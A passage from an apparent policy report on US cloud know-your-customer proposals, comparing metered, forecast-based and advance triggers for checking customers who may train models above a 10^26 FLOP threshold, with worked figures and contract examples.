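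The reporting period was 15 calendar days, counted from the covered transaction or from when the provider or its reseller knew that one had occurred. The text doesn't specify which date governs if the two differ. The later date is the natural reading because the duty to report depended on knowledge. If a customer explains its plans at signing, the dates are the same. If the example company were foreign and signed two months before delivery, its provider would have to report it about six weeks before the first chip ran. If the chips were available on the day of signing, the company could perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a sixth of 10²⁶, before the report was due. If the customer hid its plans, the period would start only when the provider found out or could no longer claim ignorance.

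For sales through foreign resellers, the reseller had 15 days to report to the US provider, again counted from the transaction or from knowledge of it, and the provider had to file the report within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines can conflict. A reseller that learned on day 20 what its customer was doing would have until day 35 to report, five days after the provider's deadline.

To complete a report, the provider would have had to do much of the work of an enhanced check. It had to identify the customer's owners and state the run's expected size and dates, which chips the run would use, and how the trained weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) were protected. It also had to list any security incidents in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code. After filing, it had 15 days to answer any follow-up questions from BIS, and 15 days from learning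 of an error to correct it. Section 7.308 did not require the provider to refuse the customer or pause the run, although the proposal's separate identity rules envisaged restrictions on accounts whose owners the provider was still verifying.

The proposal included usage monitoring as a supplement. A transaction that wasn't covered at first became covered if a later development meant that it could result in training a model of concern. In the third example given by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a US company is training a model for a foreign client when changes to the procedure, or new insights into the model's abilities, give it reason to believe that the model will qualify. That company can see what is happening because it is doing the training itself, but a provider that only rents out machines would have to rely on its usage data. Under section 7.304, providers would have described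 to the Commerce Department each year the tools they used "to detect a training run" of this kind. BIS also asked the public which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign person was training such a model. A metered total above a set number of operations would be an obvious candidate, and it would catch customers who had not told the provider their plans.

None of this was in force by mid-2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. The proposal would have amended part 7 of the Commerce Department's regulations, which the department moved to part 791 in July 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology*, 2024). On July 16, 2026, part 791 had no section for cloud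 providers in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. The corresponding section numbers were used for rules on connected vehicles.

The reporting duty had also lost its basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed the department to write it. The identity checks came mainly from an earlier order of January 2021. A 2026 summary of the department's regulatory agenda by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not list the proposal as pending, completed or withdrawn. The omission is weak evidence, since the summary covers only rules that affect trade. The summary does list a rule on the risks of certain transactions involving data centres as a long-term project.

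### What commenters thought providers could know

The public had until April 29, 2024 to comment on the proposed rule, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), which describes the proposed duties as including significant monitoring. Feldgoise and Dohmen gave the fullest answer on what a provider could be expected to find out. A provider would have to know whether a model was "large" and whether it had the potential for malicious use. To judge size, they recommended a compute threshold as imperfect but probably the best option available. They suggested that BIS could require providers to "screen for compute uses that exceed a certain threshold", which amounts to a metered trigger.

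Feldgoise and Dohmen were much more doubtful about the second. By their reading, any model that can write computer code is potentially capable of malicious cyber activity, which would include most recent language models. A narrower definition would also be a problem, because developers themselves often don't know what a model can do until they have tested it extensively, and sometimes not until after its release. They described a developer that trains a model in several rounds, each above the compute threshold. The model might show no worrying capability after the first round and acquire one by the last. A provider metering usage would see every round cross the threshold but couldn't tell which one produced the capability.

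This is a sound reason not to make the provider judge a model's capability. A meter can show that a customer has used a lot of compute, and a regulator or evaluator can then examine the model. Feldgoise and Dohmen also warned that a low threshold would send a regulator more models than it could review, while a high one would miss smaller models that were still dangerous. Developers have strong incentives to get the same results from less compute, so the threshold would need regular revision.

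They also raised the problem of divided training. A developer can already spread a job across data centres and may be able to spread it across several providers, so that none of them records a total above the threshold. As with divided capacity, only an authority with every provider's records could add up the totals, and the records would have to include totals below the threshold. Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted BIS to start with identity checks and delay the AI reporting duty until US allies adopted similar rules. Otherwise, they argued, foreign developers might move to providers outside the United States.

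Two industry-minded comments were more hostile, though their objections bear less directly on detection. One, from the i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about the proposal, including its likely effects on users who value the privacy of sensitive personal and commercial information. Privacy concerns grow with the depth of monitoring. A provider can count chip-hours without reading any customer data, but might have to inspect code or data to confirm what a job is for. A simple meter is less intrusive than either a technical inspection or an advance questionnaire about the customer's plans.

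The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had not published enough evidence to show why the proposal was needed or how it would work. It also feared that foreign customers would see the rules as US government interference in their use of American clouds. A high metered threshold would not address the lack of evidence, but it would limit the second problem, because nearly all foreign customers would stay below it and never face an enhanced check.

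### When the run ends before the check begins

The main objection to a metered trigger is that a customer may cross the threshold only when the model is finished. The example company might not cross it at all. On exact figures, its 38,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation would perform 9.94 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would hand back the chips about 14 hours short of the 10²⁶ threshold. A customer who knew the threshold could plan to stay below it.

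How serious the objection is depends on the size of the run compared with the threshold. The table assumes a threshold of 10²⁶, a 90-day run, and the same eight-day delay as before.

| Size of run | H100s needed | Threshold crossed | Check finished | Run completed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 38,000 | At the end | 8 days after the end | All |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 76,000 | Day 45 | Day 53 | 59% |
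| 5 × 10²⁶ | 190,000 | Day 18 | Day 26 | 29% |
| 10²⁷ | 380,000 | Day 9 | Day 17 | 19% |

For a run ten times the threshold, a metered check can finish with most of the training still to come. If frontier runs grow while the threshold stays fixed, the largest runs will reach it earlier in training. Lowering the threshold has the same effect. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the company with 38,000 H100s would set off the trigger on day 9, and the provider would decide on day 17, with about four-fifths of the run left. But the provider would have to check every customer who uses about $21 million of compute, and would be deciding about a job already under way.

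Supporters of metered checks can also reply that the provider can refuse access to compute later. A model earns money only when people can use it, and serving millions of users takes many chips. The developer will also want compute to train its next model. A company that expects to train every year has a lot to lose if its provider closes its account, and it has more to lose if other providers learn why.

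But refusing service later does little to stop a customer who needs only one model. The trillion-parameter model described earlier takes up two terabytes, which fits in the memory of four machines with eight 80-gigabyte H100s each. Anyone who has copied the weights could rent those 32 chips, far below any threshold discussed so far, from a provider that had never heard of the training run, and run the model for a small group of users.

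## Checking when a forecast says the threshold is near

A provider that meters usage knows how much compute a customer has used and how many chips the customer holds. It can therefore estimate when the customer will reach the threshold and start the enhanced check as that date approaches.

Egan and Heim outlined this approach in 2023, in combination with checks at signing. Many contracts state the total compute the customer is buying, so the provider can check those customers when they sign. Other customers cross the threshold only through later purchases. For these, Egan and Heim want the provider to monitor use continuously and begin the check before the customer reaches the threshold.

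They expect few customers to need the monitoring. Training chips are scarce enough that anyone who wants thousands of them has to ask in advance, and a purchase worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team, so the provider will usually know about it. They also expect most customers to use far less than the threshold, a handful to use far more, and hardly any to come near it. If that is right, early warnings will lead to few unnecessary checks, because almost every customer who sets one off will go on to cross the threshold.

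That expectation is weaker now than it was in 2023. Egan and Heim covered model development but not large-scale deployment, and a large customer can also cross the threshold by answering queries alone. A sales team's knowledge of a customer also doesn't amount to a check. In spring 2026, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued in *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that providers probably learn something about their largest customers, but only informally, with no binding duty to verify it or tell the government. The fellow's example was Shenzhen University, which used restricted Nvidia chips through AWS. Reuters journalists discovered this in Chinese procurement documents.

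Egan and Heim are less clear about when the check should start. In their main text, the customer enters the process before reaching the threshold. In their appendix, they suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold for customers whose total compute needs aren't known in advance. The provider would then start the check when the customer reaches the threshold, and end access if the customer had not already completed it. But a check that starts at the threshold can't already be complete, so a provider that followed the appendix exactly would cut off every customer who hadn't volunteered for the check early. It makes more sense for the provider to start the check when it issues a warning and require the customer to complete it by the time they reach the threshold.

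Heim and Egan repeated their 50% and 80% warnings that December in a comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023). They supported 10²⁶ operations as the initial threshold and proposed two kinds of monitoring below it. Providers would tell each other about customers who were getting close, using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the names common to two lists without revealing the rest. The Commerce Department would also collect figures every six months on how much compute providers had contracted to each region. Those figures might reveal a trend, such as a jump in demand from China, but a 90-day training run could start and finish between two collections.

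The total compute on a bill is an upper limit on what any one training run could have used, so Heim and Egan would use it only as a first filter.

### What later proposals added

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require providers to log use under verified identities and refuse above-threshold compute to unverified customers. Under such a rule, a growing customer would have to complete the check before reaching the threshold or stop work once it got there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes the warnings Egan and Heim describe in its survey of monitoring methods, and notes that providers can issue them without access to the customer's data or code.

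In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think identity checks by chip exporters work well as a screen before a sale but cannot serve as ongoing monitoring, which supports combining the two kinds of check. They also describe an audit of the computing capacity that cloud providers have supplied to customers. They call this method novel, rate its effectiveness as medium and include it among measures that could be in place within about a year. An auditor who came once a quarter might find a 90-day run only as it ended, so audits cannot replace a forecast, but they could test whether a provider had added up its customers' compute correctly and started its checks on time.

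Other American proposals have moved away from estimating compute. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) recommends that Congress tell BIS to finalise the identity checks it proposed in January 2024 but drop the duty to report on AI models. That would end reports of the expected compute and planned dates of foreign customers' training runs, which a forecaster would want. *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), a bill from Gottheimer, a member of Congress, would have providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little compute they use. This would leave no threshold to forecast, but providers could hardly give every foreign account the deeper review that an enhanced check involves.

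### The rule and a worked example

Egan and Heim do not say how close to the threshold counts as "approaching". The rule and figures below are an illustrative calculation, not a published one. Let T be the threshold, C the compute the customer has used so far, r the compute its current capacity can perform in a day, and L the lead time in days. The provider starts the check as soon as

(T − C) / r ≤ L

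The left-hand side is the number of days until the customer crosses the threshold. In practice the provider would do the following:

1. Add each day's use to C.
2. Calculate r from the chips the customer holds and an assumed utilisation.
3. Divide T − C by r, and start the check if the answer is L or less.
4. Repeat the calculation with the higher r whenever the customer asks for more chips, before granting them.

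The provider should base the rate r on the chips the customer holds rather than on recent use. If a customer paused its job for a week to fix a fault, a rate based on that week would be close to zero, and the provider would forecast that the customer was years from crossing the threshold. A customer could also pause on purpose to avoid the check.

If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and the check takes 30 days, the time to start it depends on how many chips the customer has. At the usual 34% utilisation, 20,000 H100s perform 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP a day and reach the threshold in about 172 days. The check has to start by day 142, when the customer has used about 83% of the threshold. With 100,000 chips, the customer reaches the threshold in about 34 days, so the check has to start by day 4, at about 13% of the threshold. With 200,000 chips, it takes about 17 days, so the provider would have to start the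 check at least 13 days before delivery. Any trigger based on usage would come too late, and the provider would need an advance trigger instead.

The table compares this rule with Egan and Heim's fixed warnings, and includes the company with 38,000 H100s.

| H100s | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Days left at the 50% warning | Days left at the 80% warning | When a 30-day check must start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
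| 20,000 | 172 | 86 | 34 | Day 142, at 83% |
| 38,000 | 91 | 45 | 18 | Day 61, at 67% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 17 | 7 | Day 4, at 13% |
| 200,000 | 17 | 9 | 3 | 13 days before delivery |

A warning set at a fixed percentage of the threshold gives the provider the least notice about the customers who use compute fastest. If the check takes 30 days, the 80% warning comes early enough only for customers with fewer than about 23,000 H100s, and the 50% warning only for those with fewer than about 57,000. For small customers, both warnings come earlier than necessary. If a customer has 10,000 H100s, the 50% warning would come 172 days before the crossing, 142 days earlier than the check requires.

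The provider can wait for usage data only if the customer needs longer than the lead time to reach the threshold. If the customer needs many times the lead time, the provider can wait until most of the compute has been used and check only the customers who are close to the threshold. If the customer needs about as long as the lead time, the check has to start when the job does, and if the customer needs less, the check has to start before the job. The formula also covers the other two positions. With a lead time of zero, the provider would wait until C equals T, which is a metered trigger.

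When a run is much larger than the threshold, its total length is a poor guide to whether a check will finish before the run crosses the threshold. The 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP described earlier passes 10²⁶ on day 9, so a 30-day check started on the first day could finish well before the run ends but still be three weeks too late.

The forecast also handles customers that a capacity threshold or a meter would misclassify. A customer who rents 38,000 H100s for an afternoon is 91 days from the threshold and faces no check. A developer who runs 9,500 for a year would cross the threshold on about day 362, so the provider would start the check around day 332. The company that hands back its 38,000 chips 14 hours before it would cross the threshold would never set off a meter, but the forecast would trigger a check on day 61.

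That last result holds only if the provider ignores the end date in the contract. Otherwise the provider would correctly predict that the company will stop just short of the threshold, and do nothing. Ignoring the end date is reasonable for a long booking, which the customer may extend. For a very short booking, it causes the same false alarms as a capacity threshold, because anyone who rented 200,000 chips for an afternoon would appear to be 17 days from crossing. A provider could compromise by assuming that every booking will run a few weeks longer than the contract states.

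### How realistic 30 days is

The 30 days in the example is an assumption, and some parts of an enhanced check should be much quicker than others. Egan and Heim list what a provider might collect, starting with proof of incorporation, a registered address and directors' names, then the birth dates, nationalities and identification numbers of key staff and owners. They expect most customers to have all this ready because their banks already ask for it. Software could speed up the checking. Avellar and Grunewald describe platforms that search corporate filings for concealed ownership, and think language models could do much of the document review in export controls.

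The customer's plans are harder to check, partly because, as Egan and Heim acknowledge, some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to look at a customer's data. If a government also has to approve the customer, the provider no longer controls the lead time. Avellar and Grunewald reported that in July 2026 BIS was struggling to carry out its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology.

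Related procedures give a rough idea of how long an enhanced check might take, though none of them is an enhanced check. AWS and Google take five days to review a reservation. At the other end of the range, existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence under the November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster. Those 90 days must cover both the application and the government's decision, so they probably overstate how long a provider's own review would take.

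The next table gives the largest number of H100s a customer could hold for a check to finish in time if the check started as early as the first day of use.

| Lead time | Comparable period | Limit for a 10²⁶ threshold | Limit for a 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Review of a reservation at AWS or Google Cloud | 688,000 | 69,000 |
| 15 days | Reporting deadline in BIS's 2024 proposal | 229,000 | 23,000 |
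| 30 days | The assumption above | 115,000 | 11,500 |
| 90 days | Licence deadline in the November 2026 rule | 38,000 | 3,800 |

If a check took five days, a provider could use the forecast trigger at 10²⁶ FLOP for all but enormous customers. The company with 38,000 H100s could train until about day 86 before its check had to start. If the check took 90 days, it would have to start on the first day. Cutting the lead time therefore helps a lot in avoiding unnecessary checks, because the provider can wait longer to see whether a customer stops, scales down or turns out to be harmless.

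Forecasting is much less useful at a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level the EU uses. If a check takes 30 days, the provider would need an advance trigger for anyone holding more than 11,500 H100s. A scheme with a threshold that low has to rely mostly on advance checks unless it can complete checks very quickly.

How quickly customers reach the threshold matters as much as how long the check takes. Heim and Egan calculated that a run of 10²⁶ operations in 60 days would need at least 48,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. In a run of that length, a 30-day check has to start at the 50% warning to finish before the threshold, because the 80% warning would leave only 12 days. They chose 60 days to illustrate the size of the cluster, so it isn't evidence of how long real runs last.

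Growth in training compute will shorten the time available if the threshold stays where it is. Egan and Heim expected the compute needed for training to keep doubling every six to 12 months. If a developer starts with the example company's 38,000 H100s and doubles its capacity at that pace, while each run still lasts 90 days, the time it takes to reach 10²⁶ FLOP would fall from 91 days to 45 after one doubling and 23 after two. It would drop below 30 days after 10 to 19 months, and from then on a 30-day check based on usage would always be late. Raising the threshold in step with the largest runs would keep the forecast usable, but Egan and Heim point out that better algorithms may justify lowering it.

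### Errors in the forecast

A wrong utilisation figure does more harm in a forecast than in a meter, because it distorts the estimates of both how much compute a company has used and how fast it will use the rest. If the provider assumes 34% for the company with 38,000 H100s and the company achieves 45%, the provider will start its 30-day check on day 61, believing that the company has used 67% of the threshold. The company will actually have used about 89%, and it will cross the threshold eight days later.

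Assuming the wrong arithmetic precision can cause a larger error. If the company trained in 8-bit arithmetic at 34% of the higher 8-bit peak, and the rule counted those operations like any others, the company would cross the threshold on day 45. A provider that assumed 16-bit arithmetic would start the check 15 days later.

The provider is safest assuming a utilisation near the top of the plausible range. If it assumes 50%, it would start the example company's check on about day 32. The company would have 37 days left before crossing if it achieved 45%, and 59 if it achieved 34%. The check would begin about a month earlier than a perfect forecast required, but the provider would have time to finish it. The provider could also ask the customer which precision it uses, since a customer has little reason to hide that unless it is trying to avoid the check.

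The forecast errs in the opposite direction when a customer uses some of its capacity for other work. Egan and Heim note that development involves repeated refinement, so a customer's total use could be two to four times the compute of the training run. An account that reaches 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore have used only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ on the training run. The provider could allow for this by doubling the account's threshold, but a customer who put nearly everything into one run could then train a model with almost 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the deadline. Checking some customers too early seems the smaller mistake, at least while there are few of them. The customer can show during the check how it divided its use.

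A rolling 12-month total creates a different kind of false alarm. A customer who has run 9,000 H100s continuously for a year has used about 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that rate the customer will never cross the threshold, because a day of old use drops out of the total for every new day that enters it. The simple formula leaves out this expiring use, so it gives a crossing date 18 days away, which triggers a check. The provider has to subtract the use that will expire before the forecast date.

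When a customer splits a training run between providers, each provider forecasts that the run will cross the threshold later than it does, or not at all. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that training methods that need little communication between sites make such splitting significantly more feasible.

Forecast errors caused by sudden expansion are the hardest to repair, because an accurate forecast can become useless within a day. For example, a customer that has run 20,000 H100s for 100 days has used about 58% of the 10²⁶ threshold and has 72 days left at that rate, so the provider has no reason to start a 30-day check. If the customer then adds 80,000 chips, the time left falls to 14 days. If the provider starts the check only when the new chips begin work, the customer will have exceeded the threshold by about 45% by the time the check ends.

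The provider can avoid this by calculating, before it grants the request, how fast the customer could go without crossing during the check:

largest safe daily rate = (T − C) / L

Here the limit is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, or 48,000 H100s. The provider could deliver 28,000 of the extra chips immediately and begin the check the same day, then release the other 52,000 if the customer passes. A limit like this slows the customer's expansion without interrupting its existing job.

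Most expansions this large will give the provider some warning. Under the limits described earlier, an AWS customer can add at most 2,048 GPUs without talking to anyone. A company running 38,000 H100s and 31 days from the threshold would reach it only about a day and a half sooner by adding that many. Larger additions need a negotiation, and Egan and Heim recommend that the provider look again at a customer whose increase goes beyond the expected scope of its stated project. If the contract schedules later deliveries, the provider should include them in its forecast from the day of signing and add up each day's compute using the capacity the customer will have that day. It would then see the customer's jump to 100,000 chips months ahead and could finish the check before the new chips arrived.

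## How well requested and reserved capacity predicts a training run

A forecast improves as usage data comes in, and metering requires no prediction. An advance trigger relies only on the customer's request, so it works well only if customers who seek a lot of capacity usually train a large model with it. How often they do depends partly on how much the capacity costs them.

Quota requests are the weakest evidence. A higher quota is free, and reaching the limit partway through a project is disruptive, so a sensible customer asks for more than it expects to need. There seems to be no public data on how much of their quotas customers use. The nearest evidence comes from research clusters, where users often get chips without paying by the hour. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a monitoring study, found that half of all jobs kept the GPU's processors less than 5% busy on average, and over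 70% used less than a fifth of its memory. This is partly because the cluster allocates whole GPUs even to jobs that need less. The figures also count jobs rather than chip time, so a few large jobs that used their chips fully would barely affect them. Even so, a quota request alone is poor grounds for an enhanced check.

A customer who has paid for a reservation has a much better reason to use it. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s that a single project had to itself. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the project further trained two existing language models for medical use. Jobs on 17 or more machines (at least 136 GPUs) made up 3.3% of all jobs but used 73.3% of GPU time. The median job on 17 to 32 machines kept its GPUs busy 98.4% of the time, though a busy GPU can still run well below its peak speed.

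The reservation was a good sign that training would happen but a poor guide to the size of any one run. The operator had sized the cluster to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) within four months. That takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. At 34% utilisation, 800 H100s could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, so a provider that multiplied chips by days would have overestimated the planned run by a factor of about 22. The operator wanted the extra capacity for repeated and overlapping runs.

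A training run can end earlier than even its developer scheduled. On the same cluster, 73.5% of GPU time went to jobs that users cancelled. Konishi and colleagues explain that developers set a generous maximum length and stop the run once the model no longer improves.

### How AI developers divide their compute

Much larger companies also spend most of their compute on things other than the final training run, which produces the released model. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. These totals came from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so they included projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also assumed that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. It then estimated the cost of each released model's final run, and these costs added up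 to roughly $500 million, a tenth of the research and development total. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also estimated the share of research and development compute spending that went to final runs at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which each disclosed a year of compute spending in stock-market filings. They converted the estimated FLOP of each company's models into dollars, assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a range of utilisation rates. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share would fall to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is hard to estimate. These figures cover only three companies. Final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat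 higher than their share of spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

A provider that judged Z.ai by its capacity would have overestimated the size of its training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million on research and development compute in a year, which buys about 10²⁶ FLOP at the $2.50 per chip-hour and 34% utilisation assumed earlier. But it divided only 12.3% of that, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, among several models.

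The table shows how many H100s a customer would have to hold for a year before its final training runs totaled 10²⁶ FLOP, if operations were split between final runs and other work in the same proportions as spending.

| How the customer divides its compute | Share for final runs | H100s held for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one run | 100% | 9,400 |
| Like MiniMax | 22.6% | 42,000 |
| Like Z.ai | 12.3% | 77,000 |
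| Like OpenAI in 2024 | 9.6% | 98,000 |

Including inference raises the last figure to about 130,000. A single model above the threshold would take even more chips, because each company's share covers several models. Egan and Heim estimated that a developer's total compute use is two to four times that of the training run, but this now looks low, since these shares imply four to ten times. A metered total also doesn't show how much compute went to a single training run, although a provider with usage records can at least look at the size of individual jobs.

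For the very largest customers, capacity no longer distinguishes training runs from other uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (a count that converts other chips by speed), with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million. That many H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days if they all worked on one run. But OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D.

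A growing budget does not necessarily mean a larger training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Capacity would have predicted the GPT-4.5 run well, however. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which at 34% utilisation comes to between 1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

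### What a provider learns from a large contract

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. If these were all H100s working on one run, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 16 days. An advance trigger would have flagged the contract, but Anthropic presented the deal as a way to raise usage limits for customers of its Claude models. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for its products had taken the company by surprise.

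*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis, compares what the two companies' filings disclosed about their compute deal. By June the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. SpaceX therefore knew the sites, chips, delivery schedule and price at signing. It knew less about how long Anthropic would stay. After three months either side could leave on 90 days' notice, so the nominal three-year deal guaranteed only about six months.

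The amount also changed quickly. By October the companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion in total. The price would be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. A provider that checked the customer only at the first signing would have assessed a deal with 40% of that monthly price.

The deal between Anthropic and SpaceX also left little time for a check. The companies made their first agreements in May, and capacity began to ramp up the same month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A 30-day check that started at signing could have finished after the first machines were running.

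Adding up the GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 would probably overstate the largest training run they could support. SpaceX had trouble with communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Constantin (2026), *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* notes that SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus 2 when it leased out Colossus 1. Colossus 1 therefore went from training SpaceX's models to serving Anthropic's with no change in its number of chips.

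SpaceX can find out how Anthropic divides the machines between training and inference only after delivering them, and even then it sees only part of Anthropic's work. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has built software that places jobs on different chips at several cloud companies. Anthropic's other contracts run for one to 20 years, and some don't begin until 2028 or later, which is too far ahead to say which project will use the capacity.

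Signed compute contracts aren't always firm. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of how much its customers use its models, which gives it a strong reason to keep the chips in use. But according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, $213.8 billion of its commitments either depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or allow termination. Anthropic also buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, which came to $5.0 billion in one quarter.

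A contract of this size is very good evidence that a customer could train a frontier model, but weak evidence of whether or when it will start a particular run.

### Which customers a capacity threshold gets wrong

Suppose a provider checks every customer who seeks at least 19,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days. A customer who holds 30,000 for a year and divides its compute as Z.ai did would use only about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for final runs, spread over several models. The provider would check this customer even though none of its models would come near 10²⁶ FLOP. It would miss a customer who holds 12,000 H100s for a year and puts four-fifths of the compute into one model, which is enough to take that model just past 10²⁶ FLOP.

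Raising the threshold reduces needless checks but misses more large training runs. At 9,400 H100s, the provider would catch every customer who could reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a year at 34% utilisation, but would also check many more who never train a model that large. At 98,000, it would avoid most of those needless checks but miss any smaller developer that put most of its capacity into one large run.

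At the scale of 19,000 H100s, missing a training run seems worse than running a needless check. Holding that many chips costs about $35 million a month, so few customers would face one.

The balance is different at the American export threshold of about 760 H100s. The Japanese medical project's 800 chips would have exceeded it, though they couldn't perform even a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Many other customers are probably in the same position. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading developers at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million by then, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Most of the world's AI chips were therefore not being used for frontier developers' work.

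A developer can also stay below every provider's threshold by splitting its capacity between them. SpaceX's trouble connecting its own data centres suggests that spreading one run across several providers' sites would still be difficult. A developer can more easily do its experiments and inference elsewhere and keep one provider's chips for the final run. That provider would then see a modest customer using an unusually large share of its capacity for a single training run.

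The remaining missed training runs occur when a customer switches approved capacity from inference to training, which requires no new request. The provider already knows who is doing the training if it checked the customer thoroughly at signing, but it knows much less if it waived the check because the chips were for inference.

### Comparing the declared purpose with actual use

Excusing some customers is still the obvious way to reduce needless checks. A provider could ask everyone above the capacity threshold for a short declaration giving their main purpose, the most chips any one job will use, and the expected compute of their largest training run. Customers who declare only inference or small experiments would skip the enhanced check unless their use later went beyond what they declared.

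A provider can start the comparison with coarse signs such as load pattern and duration. Demand from users rises and falls over the day, while a large training run keeps thousands of chips at a steady load for weeks. On the Japanese cluster, most jobs ended within tens of minutes, but 13.6% of those on 17 to 32 machines ran for more than a week. A provider can learn little from low memory use because the normal range for inference is wide. *Harvest* (2026) cites a measurement from one large cloud company's inference cluster in which average memory use was 43% and the median was 29%.

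Suppose the provider needs a week to notice that a customer has switched to a large training job, and then 30 days for the enhanced check. By the end of those 37 days, a customer with 38,000 H100s would have used 41% of the 10²⁶ threshold, so the check would finish in time. A customer with 200,000 would have used more than twice the threshold. Under these assumptions, a declaration can safely replace an advance check only for customers with fewer than about 93,000 H100s.

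Some training also looks like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, so the chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do when serving users. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of only 5% to 20% for this kind of training. A provider looking for a steady, intense load could miss it, and a developer that declared its workload as inference could run a lot of reinforcement learning before anyone questioned the declaration.

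Ordinary job records won't settle whether a job is a training run. *OmniPilot* (2026) searched the records of 500,000 jobs on a shared cluster and found only 903 that appeared to run vLLM, a common program for serving language models. The records included utilisation and whether each job had finished properly, but not which model it ran. The cluster may have had few vLLM jobs, so the count doesn't show how many the search missed. A cloud company that rents out whole machines may see even less, because customers often run their own scheduling software on them.

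Power use might help, since a provider can measure it without opening the customer's files. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) is a public collection of power readings, taken about ten times a second, from GPUs fine-tuning and serving several families of language models. Researchers could use it to test how well power alone separates the two activities, although fine-tuning on a few GPUs may look quite different from a frontier run on tens of thousands. A customer can also vary the load to deceive the provider. Heim and colleagues list making these methods robust to evasion among the unsolved problems.

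Honest customers may have reasons to keep a declaration vague. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent it compute and compete with it, could learn about its computing needs and use that knowledge in their own strategies. A declaration that gave the size of its next training run would give them that information. Developers would probably be more candid if the detailed plan went to a regulator and the provider received only the limits it had to monitor, such as the largest permitted job.

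## Whether service should continue, be capped or stop during the check

Contracts are weak evidence of what a customer will train, so some enhanced checks will start, or remain unfinished, while the customer's machines are running. The provider then has to decide how much the customer may do until the check is complete.

Heim and colleagues describe several measures short of closing an account. A provider could slow a customer's access or limit certain workloads until the necessary approvals arrive. It could also reduce the compute for a suspicious workload while someone investigates. The table lists the possible responses from mildest to most severe.

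| Response | What it prevents | What the customer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Service continues, with a deadline | Endless delay in answering questions | Train at full speed until the deadline |
| No further capacity | A sudden jump in speed | Train at full speed on the chips it has |
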